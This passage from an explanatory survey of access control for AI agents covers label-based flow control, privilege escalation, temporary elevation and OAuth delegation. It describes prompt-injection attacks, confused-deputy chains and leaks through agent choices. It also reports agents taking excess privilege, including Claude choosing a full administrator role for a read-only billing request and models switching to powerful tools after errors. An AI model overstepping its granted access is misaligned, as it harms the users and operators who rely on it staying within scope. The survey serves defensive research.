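With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more of the tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1. With the checks off, Costa and colleagues report that its extra machinery lowered utility by only 6.3%, but that figure is for o1. With GPT-4o the loss was 23.7%. (All four figures are percentage points.)

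FIDES reduces the share of tasks the agent completes from 84% to 50% with GPT-4o and to 61% with o1 (first and last columns). That is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of "a modest loss in utility". FIDES is supposed to refuse some of the lost tasks. More than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks are data dependent, and several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. Other failures were the model's mistakes, such as confusing variable names. A better model helps with those, and o1 raised utility in the travel setting from 41% to 68%.

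The tested version of FIDES did not include the restricted yes-or-no answers, because most AgentDojo tasks do not need them. Adding them might improve its utility on data-dependent tasks.

Newer models still complete fewer tasks when labels are enforced. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL in 2026 on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it completed 66.7% without policy checks and 37.5% with them. With MiMo-v2.5, it completed 70.8% and 37.5%. The confidence intervals are wide because there are only 16 tasks, but the drop is large for both models. Girrens and Wang found that task completion on AgentDojo fell from 53.0% to 29.0% when they turned on label checks in SPA, their plan-first system. They attribute the drop mainly to the integrity checks, since many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on outside information.

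AgentDojo's attacks are now too weak to distinguish good defences from bad ones. Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA and CaMeL on the Slack tasks with Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5. Every model resisted all 105 attacks with both systems, even without policies. Because stronger attacks exist, Zhou and colleagues also simulated the worst case by replacing the second agent's prompt with the attacker's text alone. Over 735 runs per model, 16% to 42% of these attacks succeeded without policies, and none succeeded with them. The policies also reduced the number of tasks completed under attack from 494–558 to 294–351.

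This experiment is better evidence that enforcement works than a perfect score against attacks the model would have ignored anyway. ELBA completed roughly twice as many Slack tasks as CaMeL when both enforced their policies, so some of CaMeL's loss seems to come from its fixed plans.

Garby and colleagues point out that in 97 of the 144 banking pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file that a sensible plan for the user's task would never include. In a plan-first system, the fixed plan usually defeats those attacks whether or not the system checks labels, so only the other 47 pairs provide much evidence about label enforcement.

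### What the guarantee assumes

FIDES's formal guarantee holds only if the labels are right. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This made the comparison clean, but it also guaranteed that the labels were correct for those attacks. A developer of a real system would not know in advance which fields an attacker will use, and would also have to guess who the data's readers are. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its readers, but acknowledge that someone may have shared the email more widely.

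They also assume that user messages, the agent's setup and the descriptions of its tools are trustworthy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes fewer assumptions about the model and the tools, but its guarantees still depend on the labels and the software that propagates them working correctly. Girrens and Wang treat even a tool's name and description as possible attacks, because the planner reads them to choose tools. SPA has an optional mode that plans from the user's request alone and then matches the plan to installed tools. This mode fails whenever no installed tool fits.

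Correct labels do not guarantee that the agent reasons well. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions, which were untrusted, but left the amounts and dates visible. The agent decided that a large payment looked suspicious and changed the password. Because it had not read the description, its context was still trusted and the policy allowed the change.

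The labels can also be stricter than necessary, because FIDES gives everything the model writes the label of the model's whole context. Costa and colleagues mention a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for a smaller set of messages that would produce a similar answer, then regenerates the answer from those messages alone. The new answer needs only the labels of those messages. FIDES could accommodate this method, but Costa and colleagues did not include it.

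### Leaks through the agent's choices

Costa and colleagues prove that label tracking guarantees explicit secrecy, meaning that tool calls don't copy secrets into non-secret data. Let g be the effect of a particular sequence of tool calls on stored data. If two states d₁ and d₂ differ only in their secrets, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also differ only in their secrets. Because the definition compares the same sequence in both states, it ignores what an outsider could learn from the agent's choice of one sequence over another.

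If the agent answers quotes with standard letters that anyone may read, Dana could therefore still work out the list price by seeing which quotes it accepts, as in the previous section. Costa and colleagues chose not to cover such leaks. To stop them all, FIDES would in effect have to forbid any call that might write to a public place after any call that might have read a secret, which they judged too restrictive.

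CaMeL tries to follow secrets through a program's branches, but Garby and colleagues found two gaps. One is the notebook problem from the previous section, which occurs because CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes. The other is in the loop that restarts CaMeL after a failed attempt. That loop runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels, and each new attempt starts clean even though the last failure may have depended on confidential data. One failure reveals very little, but enough repetitions could reveal a whole secret.

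Garby and colleagues respond with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that labels decisions as well as data. They prove a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes during a task, and a proof assistant has checked the proofs.

Because model outputs are random, the definition compares probabilities. For two runs that differ only in data the observer is not allowed to see, μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) are the probabilities that the observer sees outcome q. The definition requires a function ω, with values that add up to at most 1, such that μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q. If both runs always finish, each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so both must equal ω and the observer sees the same distribution in either case. If a run sometimes fails to finish, its probabilities add up to less than 1, and the two distributions may differ.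 The definition therefore allows a program to leak information through whether it finishes.

An agent in LLMbda cannot use a retry loop like CaMeL's without carrying the labels forward, so Garby and colleagues designed their test agent, Randori, to try out its plan on artificial data until the plan works, and only then run it on real data. Because the trial data is artificial, the errors Randori learns from cannot reveal anything confidential. SPA avoids the problem by never retrying. It checks the complete plan, including both sides of every branch, before any tool runs, and ends the task if the plan fails the check.

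Garby and colleagues say that LLMbda's guarantee depends on developers labeling sources correctly and keeping checks on sensitive tools. Their model also treats all data sources as part of the program, but real mailboxes and databases are outside it.

### Labels that outlast a session

AgentDojo resets the agent's memory between tasks, so it cannot test whether data saved during one task causes harm in a later one. Suppose the agent reads an invoice on Monday and saves the details, including a bank account number that a thief has inserted. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. If the agent's memory kept the text but lost the label marking it as untrusted, the account number would look as trustworthy as anything else in its notes.

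SPA stores each result as a description, a value and a label. When Ben makes his request on Tuesday, the planner receives only the description, which is enough to decide that the saved invoice is relevant. SPA retrieves the value with its original label when the plan runs, so a policy that requires a trusted account number will block the payment. This works only if the descriptions are trustworthy, because the planner reads them.

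Girrens and Wang tested the design by linking AgentDojo tasks into sequences in which later requests depend on earlier results. With label checks on, 0.2% of attacks succeeded. When an earlier task's result was available, later tasks retrieved it in 89.9% of cases, compared with 95.4% without the checks, so hiding stored values from the planner did little to prevent their reuse. But the share of tasks completed fell from 62.5% to 35.3%, similar to the drop on the original benchmark.

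Agents can also pass data to each other. Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, proposes that messages between agents keep their labels and that each agent accept only the kinds of data its task allows. An agent then cannot remove a restriction by passing the data to another agent.

### Who decides on a release

All of these systems need exceptions. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) argue against letting the agent's own model decide when to make them, because the person who wants the data often controls much of the conversation in which the model decides. They tested a defence that instructs the model to follow a strict procedure of checking who is asking, asking the data's owner for consent and waiting for a reply. It leaked between 1.9% and 3.0% of the sensitive items under the attacks it was designed for, but between 43.8% and 75.6% under three new attacks.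 The procedure starts only when the model recognises a request for private information, and under the new attacks the model often did not, so no check took place.

Shim and colleagues' alternative, FlowSeal, checks every attempt to write or share data, regardless of how the agent's model interprets the situation. It labels records by where they came from, and ordinary code decides when a release needs review. A language model still has to judge whether a paraphrase reveals a protected record, but it works outside the conversation and sees only the records and the proposed output. FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of items across the tests and completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. Shim and colleagues left prompt injection out of their threat model, so these results do not show how the reviewing model would handle text written to mislead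 it.

Endorsement raises the same difficulty. Randori's planning model may write endorsements into its program, but only before it sees any outside data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks with enforcement on, twice CaMeL's share. Without endorsement, its completion rate fell by about ten percentage points with each of the two other models that Garby and colleagues tested. The only successful attacks, two out of 1,296 attacked runs across three models, also depended on endorsement. In both, the user had asked the agent to make a payment according to a file, and an attacker had replaced the file's contents. The label correctly marked the file as untrusted, but the planning model had already declared it acceptable. Garby and colleagues concede that nothing in the language stops a planner from endorsing too freely.

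A narrower exception limits the damage. In LLMbda, endorsing a value raises its integrity but leaves its confidentiality label alone, so no endorsement can release a secret, as Garby and colleagues prove. A program can also endorse only values from a fixed list. If the agent sorts Dana's email into one of eight categories and endorses the category, she can influence at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of what follows.

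Other designs leave the decision to a person. PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES, lets a user endorse data or approve single actions. In Zhang's system, a person must approve each transfer of data to a recipient who is not normally cleared for it. The approval names the agent, the recipient, the content, the versions of the source files and their labels. It can be used only once and does not change the labels. If Chen approves an email that gives Dana one price, and the agent then adds a second price, the email needs a new approval. Chen's approval also does not make untrusted data trusted, because the system checks integrity separately. Zhang's own evaluation found no unauthorised effects, though it covered only 33 tasks. Zhang does not claim to control what happens after delivery, so Dana can forward the price to anyone.

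## How does an agent come to use more privilege than its task needs?

Labels control where data may go, but they do not determine which operations an agent should perform. The purchasing agent can cancel an order or change a supplier's bank details without moving any confidential text. Whether it should depends on the task, so a definition of privilege escalation for agents has to account for both the task and the permissions.

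### The minimal set of actions

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as an agent taking any action outside the minimal set that would fulfil the user's request. Actions include messages to other agents and tool calls with their arguments, so paying the right amount into the wrong account counts as escalation.

Suppose Ben asks the agent when a late order will arrive. The agent needs to look up the order and email Dana. If it also opens the price list, it has escalated, even though Ben is allowed to read the list and the agent never uses it. An alarm based on this definition would go off constantly, because agents often look at things that turn out not to matter.

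Nobody could build that alarm anyway, because T_q is rarely known in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it works, so nobody can list them when Ben makes the request. Ji and colleagues call T_q "oracle-defined", meaning it comes from an imaginary source of correct answers.

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) shows that even when someone can list the operations a task needs exactly, there may be no single smallest set of permissions that covers them. Let M(s) be the operations that permission s authorises. A grant F is a set of permissions, and it authorises A(F), the union of M(s) over every s in F. The grant is sufficient for a task that needs the operations T if T ⊆ A(F), and it is smaller than another grant G if A(F) is a proper subset of A(G). Two sufficient grants can both be minimal, with neither smaller than the other.

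Xu looked for such cases in the tables that Microsoft and Google publish to show which permissions unlock which operations. There was no unique smallest grant for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace data, or for 3.2% of tasks in Google's services. For example, a program can read a project's metadata in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, with either of two permissions. One covers 286 operations in 10 services and allows writing. The other is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. Which is safer depends on whether the owner is more worried about damage or disclosure. (Xu generated the tasks by grouping related operations, so these percentages do not show how often working agents meet the problem.)

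Ranking permissions on a scale does not stop an agent from using more privilege than its task needs. Microsoft gives its permissions levels from 1 to 4. Two level 4 permissions are each enough to list and create a certain kind of access grant, but one reaches 355 endpoints and the other 11. When Xu asked six frontier models to choose from pools of sufficient grants, they chose a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option matched or beat their choice on all four of Xu's risk measures: operations, writes, services reached and administrative powers.

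### The user's permissions and the agent's

Another definition is based on who may access what, so it does not use T_q. Siu and colleagues write R for the set of permitted pairs in their access graph. They call an agent a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and R contains (agent, resource) but not (user, resource). This happens if Ana, who is not permitted to read the contract, gets the agent to summarise it for her.

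The two definitions can give opposite answers. Summarising the contract for Ana requires opening it, so opening it belongs to T_q and is not escalation under a literal reading of Ji and colleagues' definition. When the agent opens the price list during Ben's delivery query, it passes the access test because Ben and the agent may both read the list. Siu and colleagues use a separate term, capability misuse, for actions like this that the agent has permission to take but that do not serve the task.

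The access test is much easier to enforce. An enforcement point can look up Ana's permissions in the company's existing records, whereas it would have to interpret Ben's words to decide what his request needs. But the access test gives little protection when the user is a manager who is allowed to open everything.

### Broad credentials and injected instructions

Many agents start with far more access than any one task needs. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), most of them receive a tool's full permissions, such as read and write access to a whole file system, when they need only certain project files.

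Users also widen permissions to avoid interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of the coding agent's active command-line users had written standing rules that let it run some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node.js command, which in practice means any command.

Spare permissions do no harm until something, such as an injected instruction, leads the agent to use them. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL, the plan-first system from the previous section, as the controller of a smart home. The owner asked it to give his daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had tampered with the message, so CaMeL gave a stranger access instead. As in the earlier invoice example, the agent followed its plan, but an outsider chose the argument. Only a policy on that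 argument would prevent this.

### Agents that act through other agents

An agent can also exceed its own privileges by asking a more privileged agent to act for it. In another of Ji and colleagues' demonstrations, a user installs a third-party web-search agent on a system that already has an agent for the front-door lock. The search agent cannot operate the lock, but it asks the lock agent to open the door, and the lock agent complies. The lock agent is a confused deputy, as Tymshare's compiler was. Hostile text on a web page can have the same effect even if the search agent's maker is not malicious.

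Two agents can also pool their permissions. Ji and colleagues give an example from Android phones, where one app can read the user's Gmail credentials and another has internet access. If the first app passes the credentials to the second, the second can send them off the phone, which neither app could do alone.

The same can happen if the manufacturer gives one agent the price list and another the correspondence with Dana, as described earlier. If the first agent can send free text to the second, the pair can leak prices. Someone who reviews the agents' permissions one at a time will miss this, because each agent's permissions look suitably narrow.

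### Overreach without an attacker

Agents also take more privilege than they need when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude, the company's model, to set up read-only billing access, and Claude chose a cloud role that grants full administrative control over the whole account. A classifier that checks Claude's actions blocked this because the role granted far more access than the request called for. Anthropic mentions no attacker and does not explain why Claude chose that role. This brief account comes from the company that sells both the agent and the classifier, so it shows that such things happen but not how often.

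In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured in simulation how often agents use more privilege than a task needs. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 tasks, each with six tools that could do the job, three with ordinary permissions and three more powerful than necessary. For example, an agent that has to change an employee's manager can use the normal HR system, or it can write directly to the employee database and skip the usual validation. The agent may use any of the six tools and has five turns. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error unrelated to permissions.

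Yang and colleagues counted a run as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried every ordinary one. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Errors made over-privileged runs more common. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

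Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably stop it from using more privilege than a task needs. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, such training cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for carrying out harmful tasks from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the share of runs in which it used excess privilege rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues reran the benchmark on eight models in October 2026 and found that its main measure misses much of the agents' use of powerful tools (*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, 2026). Every ordinary tool works on the second call, so an agent never needs a powerful one. But the measure doesn't count the use of a powerful tool if the agent has already tried each ordinary tool once. Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on this measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of tasks.

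A low score can also mean the agent gave up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.5% but completed only 19.9% of the tasks, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is safe, but somebody else has to finish the job. When Parkinson and colleagues removed the errors, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks instead of 70.4%, so most of its overreach was a reaction to failure. They did not repeat this test on the larger models.

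These models are no longer the newest. *FORTIS* (2026), a benchmark that tests for the same tendency in models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, still found substantial over-privilege, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026).

Telling agents which tools are powerful helps somewhat. Parkinson and colleagues added a note to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 8/10". This reduced over-privileged runs by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant notes in the same format did not reduce them for any model. With the privilege notes alone, most models still used a powerful tool after trying all the ordinary ones. Adding an instruction to prefer low privilege and retry failed tools worked better. With both the notes and the instruction, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.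 Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer ordinary tools, which cut its rate of over-privileged tool use from 64.9% to 27.0%. Both approaches change which tools the agent tends to choose, but the agent can still use the powerful ones, and Parkinson and colleagues recommend their approach only as a complement to enforcement.

### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

Developers often control an agent by choosing which tools it can see. Giving an agent a refund tool allows it to issue refunds, but doesn't determine whether it may refund a particular amount to a particular account. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls the choice of tools "capability gating" and the decision about each call, including its arguments, "per-call authorisation". Checking the format of the arguments can't replace per-call authorisation, because a thief's account number has the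 same format as a supplier's.

Mellafe Zuvic read the public source code of three widely used toolkits: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. The audit looked for a fixed check that examines the argument values of a model's tool call before the call runs, and refuses the call if anything goes wrong. All three toolkits limit which tools an agent can use, but none has such a check by default. Developers can add one, and Stripe's servers may do more than the public code shows.

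ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, allows a call only if it passes every check that applies:

- The operator's policy lists the tool.
- Every restricted argument, such as a bank account, has an approved value.
- A payment is a finite number between zero and a set ceiling.
- The call has a key that stops the same operation from running twice, if the policy requires one.

ScopeGate also treats its own errors as refusals. The policy must never come from a model's output, because an injected instruction that requests a payment could then also cause the payment to be approved.

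In a simulated shop, LangChain's default code carried out a call that redirected the shop's payouts to an attacker's account, while ScopeGate refused the same call. ScopeGate also blocked all 48 unauthorised calls in a prepared test set. Mellafe Zuvic then gave an attacking model 40 rounds and told it the reason for each refusal, and all 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls in the control test, but with so few calls, the true false-refusal rate could still be about one in four.

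One person designed both the control and the tests, and it is unsurprising that a list of approved accounts stops payments to other accounts. Keeping the list accurate is harder, and a new supplier goes unpaid until someone adds its account. Even with an accurate list, the agent can still pay an approved supplier for goods that never arrived.

Mellafe Zuvic also reports how often 27 models attempted an unauthorised call when an injected instruction made the call look like part of the task. The average rate was 0.603 for 12 cheaper models and 0.189 for 15 flagship models. These were attempts in a sandbox rather than successful thefts, and the comparison has no confidence interval. But companies are likely to use cheaper models for high-volume work, so the agents that handle the most requests may be the ones that most need per-call checks.

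### Mandatory access control in SEAgent

ScopeGate checks one call at a time, so it cannot detect that a request to open the door began with an untrusted search agent. SEAgent, a defence by Ji and colleagues, tracks such chains of requests. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy determines what is allowed, regardless of what programs request.

SEAgent labels each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its output is trustworthy or personal. It also labels agents and databases. While a task runs, it builds a graph with an arrow for every flow of information between users, agents, tools and databases. Before each tool call, it checks the graph against its rules, which can deny the call, allow it or ask the user.

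One SEAgent rule forbids any path from an untrusted agent to a tool above low sensitivity, however many other agents are in between. The path from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool matches this rule, so the door stays locked. A rule against paths from sensitive personal data to the email tool could likewise stop agents from pooling their permissions. SEAgent allows any call that matches no rule, whereas ScopeGate would refuse a tool that its policy does not list.

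Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on two benchmarks of injected instructions, AgentDojo and a version of InjecAgent that they extended to include poisoned databases. No attack succeeded against SEAgent on either. Against an unprotected agent, 39.14% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 7% to 80% on InjecAgent, depending on the type of attack. The researchers had no large benchmark for confused deputies, so they tested SEAgent's defence against them only on the front-door example.

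API-Bank, a set of tasks with 52 tools, was used to measure how much SEAgent interferes with ordinary work. "Correct" is the share of tool calls and arguments that match the reference answer, and a false positive is a harmless task that SEAgent flags as an attack. All figures are percentages.

| Tools needed | Unprotected agent, correct | SEAgent, correct | SEAgent, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
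| 1 | 70.33 | 74.73 | 0 |
| 2 | 79.27 | 71.34 | 0 |
| 3 or more | 63.43 | 67.91 | 5.13 |

In a separate test with its memory module switched on, SEAgent averaged 68.29% correct, compared with 72.97% for the unprotected agent. The score on two-tool tasks fell from 74.39% to 50.00%, though Ji and colleagues see "no noticeable degradation" in the test results.

The 5.13% is only two false positives. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so this would remove the protection along with the false alarms. The purchasing agent would probably trigger the same rule often, since much of its work starts with an outside email and ends with a change to an order.

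Ji and colleagues limit their scope by assuming that agents escalate only when hostile outside input prompts them. The ToolPrivBench results and the billing case both contradict this assumption. In the billing case, a trusted user asked a trusted agent to use a role-assignment tool, and by Anthropic's account no untrusted source was involved. None of the rules that Ji and colleagues tested would match, so SEAgent would let the agent assign the administrator role. SEAgent can also check arguments, so an operator could add a rule against that role, but would have to think of it beforehand. The perfect scores therefore show resistance to injected instructions, which is only part of what Ji and colleagues define as escalation.

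### Rules for each task

*Progent* (2025) describes a system that sets rules for each tool and its arguments. The rules allow or forbid a call under stated conditions and can specify what happens when they block one. A language model can draft them from the user's request. For Ben's delivery query, they might allow only lookups of that order and emails to Dana's address. Rules this narrow would also block overreach, because they apply regardless of why the agent proposed the call.

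The rules are hard to get right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, and that Progent checks only tool calls, not the text of the agent's answers. Progent can also update its rules after a tool returns a result, and hostile text in that result might cause the model making the update to loosen them. ScopeGate avoids this risk by banning model-written policies, but its rules cannot adapt to each request. Drafting the rules before the agent reads any outside data is a reasonable compromise, though the model may still misjudge the task. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning* reports that on AuthBench, a benchmark that tests this judgment, frontier models withheld access that tasks needed and also granted access that they did not need.

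*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) is more optimistic. Companies gave people broad roles because nobody could reset an employee's permissions for every task, but an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the work. An agent, however capable, cannot misuse a credential it never receives. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) also derives permissions from the task, and treats the agent as untrusted whatever causes it to deviate. Deriving permissions this way requires precise requests. If a task refers to something indirectly, the agent should find out what is meant before submitting the task. Otherwise, the server will block the call or have to ask the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an attacker who can manipulate the request may obtain broader permissions than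 the user intended.

### Temporary elevation

Some of the privileges a task requires become clear only after work has begun, so an agent must be able to request more. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) argues that an agent's authority should be able to change, but that more consequential changes should be harder to make. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, similarly recommends starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when necessary.

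An agent can easily keep a temporary permission after it no longer needs it. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that has to copy a timeout setting from one file to another. PORTICO, the paper's enforcement point, gives the agent access to the second file only for the step that needs it and withdraws access when that step ends. It also denies access to a plausible-looking note that is not part of the task. The agent can request only the kinds of access that the task's rules already declare.

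The purchasing agent could handle Ben's duplicate supplier records in this way, by sending Chen a request with three parts:

- **Scope:** merge records 118 and 204.
- **Reason:** Ben asked for the merge this morning, and both records have the same tax number.
- **Expiry:** when the merge succeeds, or after 15 minutes.

Chen should also see any other permissions that would do the job, as Xu recommends, since there may not be one that is clearly the smallest. If the supplier database offers nothing narrower than a full administrator role, the enforcement point can hold that role and pass on only calls that match the approved scope, so the agent never receives the credential.

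Chen approves the request at 10:00. The agent's first merge attempt times out, and it tries again with the same tool. Meanwhile, it reads an emailed request to change the bank details on record 204 and tries to comply. The enforcement point blocks the change because Chen approved only a merge. The merge succeeds at 10:04, and the permission ends then instead of at 10:15. If the agent finds another pair of duplicates at 10:10, it has to ask for approval again.

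Expiry ends the permission but does not undo what the agent did with it. Anything the agent read stays in its context, and any role it assigned remains until someone removes it. In the billing case, a one-minute elevation would have been long enough to create a permanent administrator. Chen therefore has to consider both how long the agent will have access and what it could leave behind. Her approval also counts only inside the manufacturer. To change a record in the supplier's own system, the agent needs authority that the supplier recognises, such as a delegation token.

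## How can authority pass from one organisation to another?

The supplier's computers have no record of Chen and are not set up to act on her approval. If Ben wants an order delivered a week later, the date has to be changed in the supplier's ordering system. The supplier must decide whether to let an outside program make that change for someone who does not work for the supplier.

### What two companies do not share

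Inside one company, an enforcement point can look Ben up in the staff directory, apply the company's policy, record what it did and refer a difficult case to a manager. The supplier's directory does not list Ben, so the supplier will not know if he left his job last Friday. The two companies may also use the word "confidential" for different things in their policies. The manufacturer's log records what Ben asked for and what the agent read, while the supplier's log records the call that arrived and the change that followed. Someone needs both logs to tell whether the change was what Ben wanted. If it was not, Chen can stop the agent, but she cannot order the supplier to change the date back.

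The manufacturer can vouch for who Ben is and which agent works for him. Only the supplier can decide what Ben or the agent may do with its records, and it usually does so in advance by giving the manufacturer an account. Ben then gives the agent part of the access the supplier has allowed him.

### Impersonation and delegation

Ben could give the agent his password for the supplier's website, and the supplier would then see only Ben. This is called impersonation. In delegation, the agent has its own identity, and the record lists both Ben and the agent. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, based partly on industry comments, reports that sharing passwords and other credentials with agents has quickly become common.

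Impersonation makes it hard to hold anyone to account. If somebody cancels an order, the supplier cannot tell whether Ben or his agent did it. It also cannot give the agent fewer rights than Ben, or block the agent without locking Ben out. The problem is harder for companies that sell to the public, because they have little control over which agents their customers use. The FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for signing in without passwords, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but NIST describes this work as still in its early phases.

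### A delegated request, step by step

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets one program access another on a user's behalf without the user's password. The program presents a token, typically a signed record of what the program may do. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020) defines how a program can trade one token for another that suits its next call. The specification covers both impersonation and delegation.

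Suppose the supplier has agreed to accept tokens from the manufacturer's token service, and Ben asks the agent to move order 4471 from 3 March to 10 March. A delegated request could go like this:

1. Ben signs in, and the agent receives a token that identifies him. The agent has a second token that identifies itself.
2. The agent sends both to the manufacturer's token service, with Ben's as the "subject" and its own as the "actor". It also states which service it wants to call and what it wants to do there.
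3. The token service checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Ben. It can refuse, or grant less than the agent requested.
4. The token service issues a new token, and the agent presents it to the supplier.
5. The supplier checks the signature, the expiry time and the intended service, then applies its own rules to what remains.

The new token contains these fields:

| What the supplier needs to know | Field | Value |
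|---|---|---|
| Who issued the token | iss | the manufacturer's token service |
| On whose behalf | sub | Ben |
| Who is acting | act | the purchasing agent |
| For which service | aud | the supplier's ordering system |
| With what scope | scope | read order 4471 and change its delivery date |
| Until when | exp | 10:15 |

Without the "act" field, the token would identify only Ben to the supplier, and the exchange would be impersonation. The supplier's invoicing system should reject the token because the "aud" field names a different system, even though the supplier runs both.

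The scope in the table is narrower than most OAuth scopes, which are fixed strings. A scope such as "orders.write" would cover every order. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, lets a program specify details such as the order number. The supplier might also prefer to treat the manufacturer's token as evidence and issue its own, so that its systems accept tokens from only one source.

An ordinary token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who obtains a copy. Two other extensions, mutual TLS and DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), tie a token to a secret key. The agent has to prove that it holds the key, so someone who steals only the token cannot use it.

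### Shrinking the scope at each hop

Suppose the supplier's ordering system is also an agent, and it has to consult a third agent that schedules the warehouse. Each one needs less of Ben's authority than the one before:

| Holder | What it may do with Ben's authority | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | read, place, change and cancel the manufacturer's orders | his account closes |
| Purchasing agent | read order 4471 and change its delivery date | 10:15 |
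| Supplier's ordering agent | read order 4471 and change its delivery date to 10 March | 10:10 |
| Warehouse agent | read order 4471 | 10:05 |

Each time authority is passed on, the recipient may be permitted only actions the sender was permitted to take, and that permission must expire no later than the sender's. Formally, Sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Sᵢ and eᵢ₊₁ ≤ eᵢ, where Sᵢ is the set of permitted actions after hop i and eᵢ is the expiry time. Security engineers call this attenuation. Without it, an agent could gain permissions by passing a job to a helper, as the web-search agent did when it asked the lock agent to open the front door.

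The supplier's ordering agent also has its own authority, which covers every customer's orders. If the purchasing agent asks about order 4472, which belongs to a competitor, the ordering agent must check the request against Ben's token and refuse it. If it uses its own access instead, it becomes a confused deputy. Some steps, such as reserving a lorry, need the supplier's authority because Ben never had rights over lorries. The supplier therefore needs a separate rule for what its agents may do with their own permissions at a customer's request.

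Token exchange can narrow the authority being passed on but does not guarantee this, because the token service decides what scope to grant. The specification also allows a token to list earlier actors in its "act" field, but the receiver must base access decisions only on the current actor and treat the others as information. This restriction is poorly suited to a rule like SEAgent's, which blocks a sensitive call if an untrusted agent appears anywhere in the chain.

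Two Internet-Drafts, which are proposals without the status of a standard, suggest ways to make these chains more useful. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, says that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token, or to classify each actor's type. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six ways to record a chain, some of which disclose only part of it. Partial disclosure would suit a supplier that does not want customers to know which subcontractors it uses, but customers would have less to check.

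### What agent protocols and workload identity supply

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also works with tools that another company runs. In the July 2026 revision, its authorisation rules are based on OAuth. A client has to state which server a token is for, so the supplier's ordering server cannot reuse the manufacturer's token elsewhere. The server checks the token in ordinary software, outside the client's model. But MCP does not require the scope to shrink if that server passes work to another agent, or trace authority through a chain of agents.

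MCP also lets a server request more information from the user during a task. NIST warns that such requests could be used to collect passwords, which would replace delegation with impersonation. The protocol advises against using these requests to collect sensitive information.

Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, lets agents from different makers communicate. Each agent publishes a card that lists its skills, its address and the sign-in methods it accepts. The purchasing agent could use the ordering agent's card to find out how to contact it and which kind of credential to present. The supplier still has to decide what an authenticated caller may do, and the card is no evidence that the ordering agent will handle the request properly.

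SPIFFE, a standard for workload identity, gives a running program a cryptographic identity and replaces its keys automatically. This is more reliable than a password in a configuration file. Two companies can agree to recognise each other's SPIFFE identities, but an identity only establishes which program is calling, not that Ben sent it or that it may change order 4471. An agent compromised by prompt injection also keeps its valid identity.

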